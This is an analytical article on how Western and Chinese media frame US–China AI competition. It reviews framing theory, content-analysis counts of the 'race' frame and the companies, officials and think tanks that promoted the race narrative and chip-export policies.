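# The US–China "AI race" in Western and Chinese media

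## What the AI race story says, and what framing means

The phrase "AI race" describes the development of artificial intelligence as a contest that either the United States or China will win. American officials, executives and journalists use it often. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes President Donald Trump's version, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Writers in Chinese official media (outlets run by the state or the Communist Party) usually say instead that China is developing AI for everyone's benefit while the US government tries to hold China back.

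Both accounts draw on the same events. In July 2017 China's State Council, the country's cabinet, published a plan to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. In October 2022 the US government greatly widened its export controls, which restrict sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, and US technology shares fell sharply. That July the Trump administration issued its AI Action Plan, titled "Winning the Race", and in August the Chinese government issued the AI+ Initiative, a national programme for applying AI across the economy and society. Trump and President Xi Jinping then met three times in 2026: in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen on 19 November. A fourth meeting is likely in Miami in December, and all four are described in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in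 Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026).

As of December 2026, the most capable models are American, and the best Chinese models trail them by some months. In September, *In A.I. Race, U.S. Models Have the Edge* (Volz and Metz, 2026) reported that the usual Western estimate of the gap was around six months. Chinese companies make the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

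### How a frame works

Researchers who study news call a way of presenting a subject a frame. Much of their work builds on that of the political scientist Robert Entman. *Framing* (Entman, 1993) defines framing as choosing certain parts of "a perceived reality" and making them "more salient", that is, easier to notice and remember. A writer may do this to define a problem, name its cause, pass a moral judgement and recommend a remedy. Entman's example was American foreign news during the Cold War, which presented civil wars abroad as the problem, communist rebels as the cause, "atheistic aggression" as the judgement, and American support for the other side as the remedy. Every fact in such a report could be accurate, including that the rebels were communists, and the report could still leave out a land dispute that started the fighting.

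We can look for the same four functions in the full headline of Volz and Metz's New York Times article, published the day Xi's state visit began. It starts "In A.I. Race, U.S. Models Have the Edge", and a second clause credits China with "other advantages". The first three words define the problem as a contest between two countries, in which what matters is who is ahead. The cause appears only in the article, where Volz and Metz write that both sides see AI as decisive to "gaining the upper hand militarily, technologically and economically", and that mutual suspicion runs deep. The moral judgement is faint. The headline has no villain, although most of the paper's readers presumably see an American "edge" as good news.

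The headline contains no remedy. Entman expected such gaps, since a frame in a particular text need not perform all four functions. But the race metaphor readily suggests a remedy, which is to run faster. In 2025, when announcing a hearing called "Winning the AI Race", Senator Ted Cruz said the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation, not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". The remark appears in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), a paper on the use of race talk as an argument against regulation.

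In the Times article, Volz and Metz warn that the six-month figure "obscures the complex relationship" between the two countries, and the second half of the headline acknowledges China's "other advantages." But Entman distinguished between adding some contrary facts to a story and challenging its dominant frame, and the headline does only the former. It still presents the two countries as competitors in a single race. The article itself opens on whether the two governments could agree on anything about the pace of AI development, and a headline about that question would not have needed the race frame.

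Entman cites an experiment that shows how much difference wording can make. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to imagine a disease that would kill 600. They could choose a programme that would save 200 for certain, or one with a one-third chance of saving everybody and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. 72 percent chose the certain option, but only 22 percent did when the researchers described the same outcome as 400 deaths. News about AI can likewise describe the same gap as one country being "six months ahead" or the other being "only six months behind".

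The experiment does not establish how race headlines affect newspaper readers, who have other information and their own opinions. Entman wrote that finding a frame in a text "does not guarantee" any influence on what the audience thinks. A count of race stories is therefore evidence about journalists and the people they quote, and only indirectly about the public.

Entman, drawing on the sociologist William Gamson, also argued that a frame is especially powerful once it has settled into a name, such as "affirmative action", because anyone who avoids the name risks sounding uninformed. This seems to fit "AI race", which has gone some way towards becoming such a name. In *Are the US and China really in an AI 'race'?* (2026), a podcast from the Washington think tank Brookings, the China specialist Kyle Chan objected that the idea of a race "flattens everything", but three months earlier he had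 published a commentary titled *China is running multiple AI races* (2026). The race framing also appears in news about agreement. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, covers Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's announcement that Trump and Xi wanted humans always involved in military decisions that use AI, yet its opening sentence describes the two countries as competing "for AI supremacy".

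### Four contests under one word

A race needs competitors with the same goal and a way to tell who has reached it. People who speak of the AI race often specify neither. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) searched more than 4,000 English-language articles from 2012 to 2019 for what it called the competition frame. It counted references to an "arms race", a "Sputnik moment", a "battle for talent" and ordinary rivalry between companies as examples of this frame. This grouping is reasonable for a study of language, but it combines at least four claims about the world, and evidence for one may not support the others.

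The easiest claim to establish is that companies compete for customers. Prices, revenues and market shares would show it, as would buyers switching suppliers, which some do. David Edelman of MIT said on the Brookings podcast that American firms had told him privately they were uncomfortable running Chinese open models but would do so anyway, because they cost 5 percent as much as the US alternatives. Chan said that many Chinese developers, in turn, love using Claude, a model from the American company Anthropic. The competition is real, but it does not divide neatly by country. Anthropic competes with OpenAI as well as DeepSeek, and an American business that saves money by using a Chinese model has hardly lost anything to China.

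A second claim is that the two states compete for economic advantage. Evidence for this would have to include how widely factories, hospitals and offices use AI, what they gain from it, and which policies a government adopted to get ahead of the other country and not simply to grow. American export controls are one such policy, and Chan described China's answer as an attempt to reproduce almost the whole global semiconductor industry at home. It is unclear how much of one economy's gain is the other's loss. A hospital in Chengdu that reads scans faster takes nothing from a hospital in Ohio, but one country can gain at the other's expense in equipment and technical standards. Edelman, who worked on 5G policy in the Obama administration, recalled the despair of security officials who realised that American mobile networks would depend on hardware from abroad.

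An economic race would not have to produce a single winner either. Chan expects the United States to stay ahead in frontier models and the software that applies them, and China to progress faster in robots, drones and autonomous vehicles. Similarly, *China is running multiple AI races*, Observatorio Global UDLAP's summary of the commentary on multiple races, describes Chinese firms as competing on efficiency, adoption and the integration of AI into physical products, while American firms spend hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres. Chinese policy emphasises diffusion, the spread of AI into ordinary use across industries and public services.

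Only military competition in weapons can be an arms race in the strict sense, in which rival states build up arms in response to each other. To show that one exists, a researcher would need budgets, procurement records and deployments, plus some evidence that one side's purchases were a response to the other's. That link is hard to establish, since two armed forces may buy similar drones simply because drones have become useful. A high score on a coding benchmark is not evidence for or against it. Yet officials use the military term loosely. The same podcast includes a clip of Interior Secretary Doug Burgum saying that the United States "cannot lose to China in the AI arms race". The host, Ryan Hass, observes that the administration often uses the language of racing to explain its drive for more energy production and less regulation of AI companies.

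Another race is to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most cognitive work, and then to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people in nearly every field. Much of the urgency in the race story comes from the prospect of these systems. The claim that this race is happening has two parts, and they need different evidence.

One part of the story concerns intentions, since both governments would have to want to reach AGI first and commit serious money and computing power to it. Rendall and colleagues point to a 2024 recommendation from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. The recommendation shows what some advisers wanted, but not that the government had such a programme. Rendall and colleagues also conclude that China "does not yet appear bent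 on racing to superintelligence". Chan sees the clearest race to AGI among the American laboratories themselves. If that is right, there is a race to AGI, but the usual story is wrong about who most of the competitors are.

The other part concerns how much coming first would matter. It would matter enormously if it brought a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to dominate every rival, but much less if a rival had something equivalent half a year later. No one can yet settle this with data, so the dispute is about how a lead could bring such an advantage or fail to. Rendall and colleagues describe the fear that a superintelligent system could make an enemy's nuclear deterrent worthless by finding its missile submarines or running a leak-proof missile defence. They also report that the political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could work even against a superintelligence,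 and that other analysts expect spies to erase any lead. Edelman raised a more basic difficulty, that nobody will get "some big memo" when AGI arrives, and added that by some definitions a form of it may exist already.

This contest could also begin because people believe it already has. Rendall and colleagues warn of a security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to protect itself make its rival feel less safe and respond in kind. A government that wrongly thinks its rival is sprinting towards superintelligence may start sprinting too, giving the rival a reason to do the same.

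Quotations about AI have become harder to interpret because officials have changed their vocabulary. After the Washington summit, the White House announced that the two leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). When Bessent spoke in November about "SI" in military decisions, he meant AI in general. An American official who talks about winning in superintelligence may now mean chips, chatbots or weapons.

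### Western and Chinese media

"Western media" is a broader label than the evidence supports. CSET's articles came from London-based Reuters and two American publications, *Defense One* and *Foreign Affairs*. *The Many Morals of AI* (Piper and Pearman, 2026) compared 12,924 articles from North America, China, India and the Middle East, but had no European group. So "Western" here mostly means American and British, and what holds for those outlets may not hold for French or Polish ones. Edelman's main impression from the Munich Security Conference was of European anxiety about depending on American AI companies, with a parallel worry about relying on Chinese infrastructure. The US–China race is only the background to those concerns.

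Chinese media need to be distinguished more carefully, because foreign writers often quote any Chinese publication as the voice of "China". Even official outlets differ in authority. *People's Daily* is the newspaper of the Party's Central Committee and *Qiushi* is its theory journal, so an editorial or major essay in either is good evidence of what the leadership wants people to hear. Xinhua, the state news agency, publishes the standard account of leaders' meetings. *Global Times*, a tabloid published by *People's Daily*, is more combative and a less reliable guide to policy. CGTN, the state broadcaster's international channel, also runs outside opinion. *61% vs. 26%* (2026), which Tian Feng, the head of an AI think tank, wrote for CGTN's website, carries an editors' note saying that the views are the author's and not necessarily CGTN's.

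Commercial outlets such as the business magazine *Caixin* and the technology site 36Kr depend on readers, subscribers and advertisers, and they report on products, funding and disputes between companies much as their American counterparts do. But they are censored, so a lack of criticism in their coverage is hard to interpret. Private news sites are not allowed to do their own reporting on politics, so they cover summits by reprinting official reports, as official sites also do. Xinhua's report from Shenzhen, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), also ran on Guangming Online, the website of another Party newspaper. Anyone who counts Chinese articles therefore has to decide whether to count each reprint as separate evidence.

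Chinese scholars have somewhat more freedom, particularly on technical and diplomatic questions. Many write for foreign readers as well as for colleagues. Before the Beijing summit in May 2026, Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University wrote in China-US Focus that technological competition had intensified but that the two countries had still made "some constructive progress" on AI cooperation. Articles like this are not government statements, but they are partly shaped by what the government will tolerate.

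Users of Weibo, WeChat and other platforms joke, boast and complain in ways that Xinhua's editors would not, but the platforms delete posts and decide what trends, so they are a poor substitute for an opinion poll. During the Shenzhen visit, Ng reported, a clip of Trump drawing back the curtain of his limousine to look at the night sky trended on Chinese social media, and some users took it as a sign of how safe he felt in China. NCUSCR (2026), the National Committee on U.S.–China Relations, separates the views of people, companies and government in both countries, and finds that ordinary Americans and Chinese are anxious about what AI will do to their lives.

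All the articles Piper and Pearman studied were in English, including those from Chinese outlets. English-language news from China is largely written for readers abroad, so it can show how Chinese outlets present AI to the world, but it is much weaker evidence of what people in China read.

The *South China Morning Post*, which Western reporters often cite on Chinese technology, fits none of these groups. It is an English-language Hong Kong newspaper founded in 1903 (South China Morning Post, *Our Company*). It is not a Party organ, and Hong Kong journalists work under different rules from mainland journalists, although the 2020 national security law has narrowed what they can safely print. Alibaba, one of China's largest AI developers, owns the paper, so stories such as Chen's *From CXMT to Zhipu AI, Alibaba’s strategic investments are paying off* (2026) are coverage of its own parent company.

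## How often news coverage describes AI as a race

Researchers found that between 1 and 7 percent of English-language articles mentioning AI in the 2010s used the race frame, depending on the study and its method. Among American newspaper reports on China's digital technology in roughly the same period, the share was nearly half. These figures are compatible because the researchers started from different collections of articles and gave their coders different instructions.

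### What a coder has to see

The counts come from content analysis, in which researchers write a definition, apply it to every text in a collection and add up the results. *RheFrameDetect* (Ghosh and Loustaunau, 2021) describes this process for the race frame. Ghosh and Loustaunau were building software under contract to CSET, whose analysts helped write a coding guide. A commercial annotation firm then applied the guide to about 19,000 articles from 2012 to 2019. Coders recorded whether each article discussed AI and whether it described a competition between two or more actors. If it described a competition, they marked the paragraphs and exact words that did so.

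Under the guide, coders should mark "China is outpacing other countries in the development of 5G today" even though only China acts in the sentence, because a country can only outpace others. They should not mark "US-China trade war is making china stronger", which mentions two rivals and a war, because the dispute is about trade and not AI. They should also leave unmarked a sentence about a company "besieged by a U.S. effort" to win over allies, because it describes what is happening to one actor without comparing its progress with a rival's.

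The rules are sensible, but another careful reader could disagree with them. The 5G sentence presumably qualifies because of the article around it, since it is no more about AI than the trade-war sentence is. The definition also covers far more than competition between the United States and China. The guide's accepted examples include a sentence in which the Chinese company iFlyTek beats Facebook and IBM in speech-processing contests, and the coders also marked a passage about robots in an actual competition.

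Even under this generous definition, the coders found the frame in only 942 of the 14,072 articles that discussed AI, or 6.7 percent. The rate was 7 percent at Reuters, 8 percent at *Defense One* and 6.5 percent in a sample from the news database LexisNexis. *Foreign Affairs* had one such article out of 55. When two coders independently read the same article, they agreed 97 percent of the time. That is good, but two people who each marked one article in fifteen at random would still agree about 88 percent of the time.

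Reuters, *Defense One* and *Foreign Affairs* supplied 4,088 of the AI articles, apparently the same set as in *Mainframes* (2020), the CSET study described earlier. CSET reported that the number of race articles in these outlets grew after 2012, but that their share of all AI articles peaked in 2015. It interpreted the later decline in share as a sign that reporting had become more sophisticated and diverse. That may be right, but the coders found only 293 race articles in the three outlets over eight years, an average of fewer than 40 a year, so the peak in an early year like 2015 could reflect very few articles.

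*Mainframes* also sorted the articles by why the writer or speaker used the frame. Most used it to explain the state of the world. A smaller but growing share argued for a change or criticised the frame itself, and both were more common in *Defense One*, which publishes opinion and analysis, than in Reuters. So a count of race articles includes some by people who think talk of a race is a mistake.

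### A search through seven million articles

The CSET team's later study, *Contending Frames* (Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues, 2021), searched a much larger collection of more than seven million articles that American national, trade and newswire sources had published between 2012 and 2020. It found 125,567 that mentioned AI. The study compared the race frame with three others: "Killer Robots", about weapons that choose their own targets; "World Without Work", about machines that replace human labour; and "Economic Gold Rush", about AI as a source of enormous wealth. There were too many articles to read, so a program identified the race frame by looking for a mention of AI within 20 characters of a term such as "arms race", "battle", "rivalry" or "Sputnik".

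The race frame was the most common of the four, with 1,702 occurrences over the nine years. World Without Work had 688, Economic Gold Rush 670 and Killer Robots 480. In 2020 the race frame occurred 728 times and the other three together 734 times. But those 728 occurrences amounted to 1.3 percent of the year's articles about AI. The share was about the same for the whole period, so the high number in 2020 is mostly due to the growth in news about AI.

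More than 95 percent of the AI articles used none of the four frames, so someone who read every AI article of the 2010s would have seen the race story only occasionally. Many of the articles without these frames were routine financial reports, advertisements in which AI made a product better, or articles that mentioned AI only in passing. Some of them still had a frame in Entman's sense, such as those that presented AI simply as a product improvement. Imbrie and colleagues also noticed several other frames that they did not count, including AI as a tool of surveillance and AI as a brittle technology that fails in unfamiliar conditions.

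The 1.3 percent figure is too low. The coding guide counts "Chinese AI company iFlyTek often beats Facebook" as a race sentence, but "beats" comes 23 characters after "AI", just outside the program's range. Imbrie and colleagues checked 250 of the articles in which the program had found no frame, and judged that only six contained a frame it had missed. If the same error rate holds for the whole collection, the program missed about 2,900 articles, nearly as many as the 3,207 it found. Even with those added, about 95 percent of articles would contain none of the four frames. The human coders' 6.5 percent for LexisNexis suggests a larger undercount of the race frame, although they used a different sample and a looser definition.

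Machine learning did not solve the problem either. Ghosh and Loustaunau converted each article into a list of several hundred numbers representing its language, then trained programs to use these lists to recognise the articles that the coders had marked as race articles. The program that best balanced missed articles against false matches found only about a quarter of the race articles, and around half of the articles it picked out were wrong. A different program did much better with single paragraphs, finding 87 percent of those with the race frame. But this task was easier, because all the paragraphs came from articles that people had already identified as race articles.

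In *Contending Frames*, 509 of the 1,702 race occurrences come from company press releases distributed by PR Newswire, PRWeb and Business Wire. Leaving these out would raise the rate only to about 1.7 percent, because they also make up 43 percent of the AI articles. The rate at the New York Times was roughly 3 percent, and the newspaper used the Killer Robots frame (121 times) more than the race frame (105). The Wall Street Journal and the Washington Post were not in the database. The count gives a little-read press release the same weight as a front-page story, and it doesn't measure whether readers noticed or believed the frame.

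Most of the organisations mentioned in the race articles were businesses. AI companies made up 36 percent of all the organisations mentioned, US government bodies 17 percent and foreign governments 1.4 percent. Google came up most often. Donald Trump was the individual cited most, so the articles clearly cover the contest between states too, but Imbrie and colleagues did not separate it from commercial rivalry and suggested that future researchers should.

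According to one study, foreign-policy publications such as *Defense One* and *Foreign Affairs* began to describe AI in more varied ways after 2015, while outlets with a wider audience converged on the race frame. The study suggested that a hardening of opinion among specialists may have encouraged the general public to see AI as a competition, and raised the concern that this could make it harder to cooperate on standards and safety testing.

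There is only weak evidence that specialist publications dropped the race frame just as general outlets picked it up. The two specialist publications contributed 44 race articles to the hand-coded set, all but one of them from *Defense One*. Most of the articles behind the 2015 peak in *Mainframes* came from Reuters, a general news agency. In the larger collection, the race frame's share also peaked in 2015, then fell and levelled off. General outlets kept using it while the Killer Robots and World Without Work frames faded, which is a weaker kind of convergence than growing use of the race frame would be.

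### When the story is about China

The race frame is far more common in stories about China. Researchers coded 2,106 reports on Chinese digital technology in the New York Times and the Wall Street Journal and classed 1,011 of them (48 percent) as competition, 25 percent as threat, 22 percent as confrontation and 5 percent as cooperation.

| Articles in the collection | Period | How the frame was identified | Share with the race frame |
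|---|---|---|---|
| 125,567 articles mentioning AI (Imbrie and colleagues) | 2012–2020 | Race terms within 20 characters of "AI" | 1.4 percent |
| 14,072 articles discussing AI (Ghosh and Loustaunau) | 2012–2019 | Human coders, yes or no | 6.7 percent |
| 2,106 New York Times and Wall Street Journal reports on Chinese digital technology | 2016–2020 | Human coders, one of four frames | 48 percent |

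The coding scheme explains part of the jump. Every report had to go into one of the four frames, even if it fitted none of them, and three of the frames involve some kind of antagonism. The search terms included 5G, big data, cloud computing and blockchain as well as AI. The stated period runs to the end of 2023, but the yearly figures stop at 2020 and already add up to all 2,106 reports, so these data too cover only the years before ChatGPT.

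About two-fifths of the competition stories were about multinational companies fighting for markets, and the Wall Street Journal published most of these. It used the competition frame in 57 percent of its reports, compared with 39 percent at the New York Times. The coders judged three-quarters of all the reports to be neutral, so some evidently described competition with China without being hostile to it.

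*A 'New Arms Race'?* (Nguyen and Hekman, 2022) compares 3,055 texts from the *Washington Post* and Hong Kong's *South China Morning Post*. It combines manual coding with an automated method that uses a dictionary of words grouped by the frame they signal, and named-entity recognition, software that picks out the names of people, places and organisations.

The general method is easiest to follow with an invented sentence, "Washington fears that Beijing will overtake it in AI."

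1. The researchers read some of the articles and list words that tend to go with each frame. "Overtake" and "rival" might go under competition, "investment" and "growth" under economic opportunity.
2. The software labels "Washington" and "Beijing" as places. A table then assigns them to the United States and China, as it would "White House" or "Xi Jinping".
3. The program checks whether words from one of the lists occur close to these names. Here it finds "overtake" in the same sentence as both countries, and records one instance of competition between them.
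4. The program adds up the instances for each article and newspaper. The researchers compare a sample of its results with their own reading and remove words that cause too many errors.

Unlike CSET's word search, this method uses names to identify who is competing, so it can distinguish Google's rivalry with Amazon from America's with China. However, it cannot tell whether a sentence asserts or denies that there is a race, so it would count "There is no AI arms race between Washington and Beijing" as an instance of the race frame. It might also count a sentence about two companies with offices in those cities.

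Nguyen and Hekman found that the two newspapers had a similar view of what AI could do but portrayed its risks and conflicts differently. *The Washington Post* was more critical of the technology, while the *South China Morning Post* presented it as a driver of economic growth and global influence. They interpret this as a cultural difference, but with only one newspaper from each side, it could as easily be a difference between the newspapers, especially as Alibaba owns the *South China Morning Post*.

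American newspapers present some Chinese technologies as a race far more often than others. *Frame Analysis of Chinese Science and Technology Coverage in Mainstream American Newspapers* (Yang and Zhang, 2026) examines 356 articles published in the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal between 2008 and 2024. The articles covered nine subjects chosen from an annual Chinese list of the country's leading scientific achievements. Technological competition between countries appeared in 55 of the 135 articles on quantum technology, supercomputers, space and three other fields in which the list had credited China with world firsts or records. It appeared in only 3 of the 111 articles on clean energy and none of the 81 on high-speed rail. Stories about solar panels were more often about subsidies, cheap exports and bankrupt Western manufacturers.

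AI was not one of the nine subjects, but it seems closer to quantum computing than to trains because it is a prestigious technology at the forefront of research. Yang and Zhang's summary table lists only 22 articles with the technological competition frame across all nine subjects, which is impossible if the figure of 55 is right. Their text repeats the 55, so the error is probably in the summary table.

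### Coverage since 2022

All the percentages for AI news cited so far describe articles from 2020 or earlier, before OpenAI released ChatGPT and the US government imposed its October 2022 export controls. Few people outside China had then heard of any Chinese language model. The race frame may well be more common today, but we can't tell from these older counts.

Piper and Pearman studied 8,924 articles about AI from January 2022 to September 2024. They asked two language models to state the moral of each article and reduce it to at most three keywords. They did not count how often the articles described AI as a race. "Competitiveness" was less typical of the North American articles than of those from China, India and the Middle East. The North American articles stood out for keywords such as "skepticism", "risk" and "greed".

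This result is surprising if one expects American newspapers to treat AI mainly as a contest. But a story about rivalry with China could easily yield the moral "security" or "caution", and "competitiveness" may only be praise for an efficient company. The two models' rankings of keywords also overlapped only modestly. The Chinese group consisted of two English-language papers, and more than half of its articles (986) came from the *South China Morning Post*, a Hong Kong newspaper. The other 700 came from the state-run *China Daily*.

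Some researchers draw their frames from the articles instead of starting with a list. *Artificial Intelligence in 2024* (2025), a Virginia Tech thesis, did this with 300 randomly chosen articles from the New York Times, the Wall Street Journal and the Washington Post. The eight dominant frames included whether AI was a boom or a bubble, misuse and misinformation, jobs, and environmental damage. A word search for "arms race" and "Sputnik" would miss these and make the race seem a larger part of the coverage than it was. Close reading also finds things that counting words would miss. *Yellow Techno-Peril* (McInerney, 2024), for example, identifies racial rhetoric in American talk of an AI arms race.

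*The Artificial Intelligence Narrative* analyses 20,581 headlines from August 2024 to July 2025, a period that includes DeepSeek's R1 and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. Headlines are easy to collect, and many people read nothing else, but they can leave out a race frame that appears in the article. The Reuters report on Trump, Xi and military AI, for example, uses the frame in its opening sentence but not in its headline.

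Race words also appear in articles that question the race. The Washington Post article *In AI race vs US, China eyes victory in lower prices*, by Tan and Li, opens with "the competition for global dominance in artificial intelligence", then reports that Chinese AI leaders increasingly see themselves as "running a different race than their American counterparts". A human coder would immediately mark the opening as race language, but CSET's program might miss it because "competition" is 25 characters away from "artificial intelligence". Neither result would show that the article describes two countries with different goals, which is nearly the opposite of what most people mean by a race.

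Evidence about news in Chinese is much thinner. *A Critical Metaphor Analysis of the Representations of AI* (Zhang, 2025), a thesis at Hong Kong Baptist University, examined online news articles from mainland China and connected their metaphors for AI to Chinese philosophy and political ideology, among other influences. Those articles are closer to what people in China read than anything in *China Daily*, but the thesis does not give a rate to compare with the American ones. Researchers could not get a comparable rate just by translating CSET's search terms, because a search of *People's Daily* for 军备竞赛 ("arms race") would count an article accusing Washington of starting one together with an article urging China to win it. Coders would have to record which country each article describes as racing and whether the writer approves.

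## Who promotes the race story in the United States

Technology companies, defence contractors, officials and think tanks have all told Americans that their country is in an AI race with China. Most of them wanted something from the government at the time, such as contracts, fewer rules, action to keep American chips out of China, or permission to sell more of them there.

The fullest history of this lobbying is *When the Chips Are Down* (2026), by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Lu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim. Lu drew on the paper for an article in an online publication about AI, Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, which includes these examples:

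| Who | Claim | Request |
|---|---|---|
| Mark Zuckerberg, head of Facebook | Limits on facial recognition would put American companies behind Chinese ones | Lighter regulation |
| National Security Commission on AI, a federal advisory body | The United States is not prepared for competition with China | Five times as much Pentagon spending on AI, and tighter controls on chipmaking equipment |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher | The survival of the free world is at stake | A trillion-dollar expansion of computing and energy supply |
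| Opponents of SB 1047, a California AI safety bill | The bill would give China the lead | No compulsory safety tests |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | China could overtake the United States if it builds powerful AI first | Tighter controls on chip exports |
| Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips | America wins by sharing its technology with the world | Looser controls on chip exports |
| OpenAI | American AI must prevail over "autocratic" Chinese AI | Faster data-centre construction, more government use of AI, looser copyright rules |

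### Companies and the Pentagon

American worry about losing an AI race dates from the AI plan that China's State Council released in July 2017, and some of the first organisations to spread it paid to do so. Booz Allen, a consultancy and defence contractor, and the think tank CSIS ran a sponsored article in *The Atlantic*. It described the United States as "at the precipice of another defining moment in history", at least as important as the space race. Promotional material like this made up a good part of the early coverage, including many of the race mentions that CSET counted.

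In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI warned American intelligence officials about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and asked for billions of dollars of public money so that OpenAI could keep pace. The journalists Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz revealed this in a New Yorker article, which they discuss in the podcast *Sam Altman with Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz* (Klonick, Farrow and Marantz, 2026). When officials asked for a source, Altman replied "I've heard things", according to Futurism's *Mutual AI Destruction*. Intelligence agencies found no evidence of such a project (Kanchwala, 2026, *Sam Altman Accused Of Attempting To Secure Billions From US Government*), and one official concluded that the claim was a "sales pitch".

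In 2018, Zuckerberg used competition with China to argue against regulation. Senators had summoned him over the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. He told them that if they restricted innovation in areas such as facial recognition, "we're going to fall behind Chinese competitors". Two years earlier he had been trying to win the Chinese government's favor, and had gone jogging in Tiananmen Square as part of that effort.

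His argument has changed little since then. In August 2026, Meta (formerly Facebook) released new open-weight models, and Zuckerberg complained of American "restrictions" that benefit "foreign labs" (Nolan, 2026, *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*). In an essay published the same day, he called for "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals" (quoted by Rendall and colleagues).

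The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, identifies the technology industry and the defence establishment as the loudest promoters of the race story. Defence companies wanted the Pentagon to buy more AI. Alex Karp, chief executive of the software company Palantir, said that either America or its adversaries would own AI and that "we have to dominate". Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of Scale AI, which prepares data for training AI models, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. Palantir won government contracts worth up to $10 billion, and Scale signed a $249 million deal with the Pentagon in 2022.

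The National Security Commission on AI, chaired by former Google head Eric Schmidt, brought these groups together. Many of its members came from the industry. In its 2021 report, the commission said that "China's plans, resources and progress should concern all Americans" and recommended closer ties between the Pentagon and commercial AI suppliers, some of which its members knew well. The Pentagon's budget request for AI then more than doubled, from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, according to Transformer, though the armed forces also had their own reasons to want AI.

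### The case for chip controls

The Biden administration imposed the October 2022 export controls a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. In *A Costly Illusion of Control*, published in The Cairo Review, the technology analyst Paul Triolo, a critic of the policy, traces the controls to two ideas. One was compute governance, which researchers concerned about dangerous AI had developed over several years. Training a leading model takes a huge number of specialised chips, and very few companies can make them, so a government that controls the chips has some control over who builds the models. The other idea was that the United States should use its hold over "choke point" technologies to restrain its rivals, a view popular among foreign-policy officials such as Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser.

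Triolo says that supporters of compute governance at first wanted to stop anyone from misusing advanced AI, and that they came to focus on China in 2021 and 2022. Some took jobs in government, including Jason Matheny, who had studied existential risk at Oxford and worked at Schmidt's commission. According to Transformer, WIRED traced the key work on the controls to Matheny and a few others who had overlapped at CSET and the White House science office. CSET's researchers also counted race articles in the 2010s, though a centre that wanted to exaggerate the race would have had little reason to publish such low figures.

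The fear of losing a race to AGI probably explains the later rounds of controls better than the first. Transformer describes this fear as a partial motive from the start, but also reports that senior officials became much more concerned about AGI after ChatGPT came out. The first controls were already in force by then. The official justification was mostly military, including the possibility that Chinese engineers would use the chips in supercomputers to model weapons.

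By the end of 2023, officials were talking more openly about staying ahead. *The Geopolitical Chessboard* (2026) quotes Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo telling a defence conference, "We cannot let China get these chips. Period." She added that the United States was a couple of years ahead and would not let China catch up. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a January 2025 Axios report on its reporters' private conversations with Biden's senior staff. According to the reporters, officials also worried about misinformation and lost jobs, but "every risk was calculated to keep China from beating us".

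Two essays from 2024 set out the reasoning for this policy more fully. In "Machines of Loving Grace", Amodei proposed an "entente" of democracies, an idea he credited to a draft from the think tank RAND. The allies would develop AI quickly and deny their rivals the chips to do the same. They would then offer authoritarian countries a share of AI's economic benefits in return for becoming democracies. Countries that refused would face a superior, AI-equipped military. Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness", published that June, warned that the Chinese Communist Party would "[wake] up to AGI". Silicon Valley had discussed a Manhattan Project for superintelligence for years, and in 2017 Altman had said that China had one for AGI. According to *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), Aschenbrenner brought the idea into the mainstream. The US–China commission recommended a similar programme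 to Congress a few months after his essay appeared.

### Selling chips to win the same race

The day after attending Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Wang took out a full-page advertisement in the Washington Post. It read "Dear President Trump, America Must Win the AI War", and a code at the bottom led to a letter with a five-point plan.

The new Trump administration already accepted that the United States was in an AI race with China, but it changed Biden's policies. On his first day in office, Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI. DeepSeek released R1 the same day. David Sacks, then the White House's lead adviser on AI, said the model showed that Trump had been right to revoke the order, because it had "hamstrung American AI companies" without regard to whether China would do the same.

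The administration took longer to loosen controls on chip exports. In April 2025 it tightened them by banning exports of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with Biden's rules. By September it was planning to let Nvidia and its competitor AMD sell chips in China in return for 15 percent of the revenue. In December Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, Nvidia's second most powerful chip.

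The reversal reflected a disagreement about what it would mean to win. Amodei and many Biden officials thought the winner would be the first country to reach AGI. Computing power matters most in that kind of race because it lets a laboratory train stronger models sooner, so every advanced chip sold to a Chinese developer shortens the American lead. But Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, said that the expectation of AGI arriving soon was a harmful distraction and "now effectively proven wrong". If reaching AGI first does not decide the race, there is less reason to cut off China's chip supply. Sacks said that the United States would win when "the world runs on the American technology stack", meaning its chips, software and models.

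*Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers*, published by Axios, covered a Washington conference where both sides spoke. Krishnan said the country needed a "metric for winning" and proposed market share. Amodei said chips might be the only advantage the United States had left, and that selling them to China was "mortgaging our future as a country". Selling Nvidia chips to a Chinese company would therefore be a gain by Krishnan's measure but a loss in Amodei's view.

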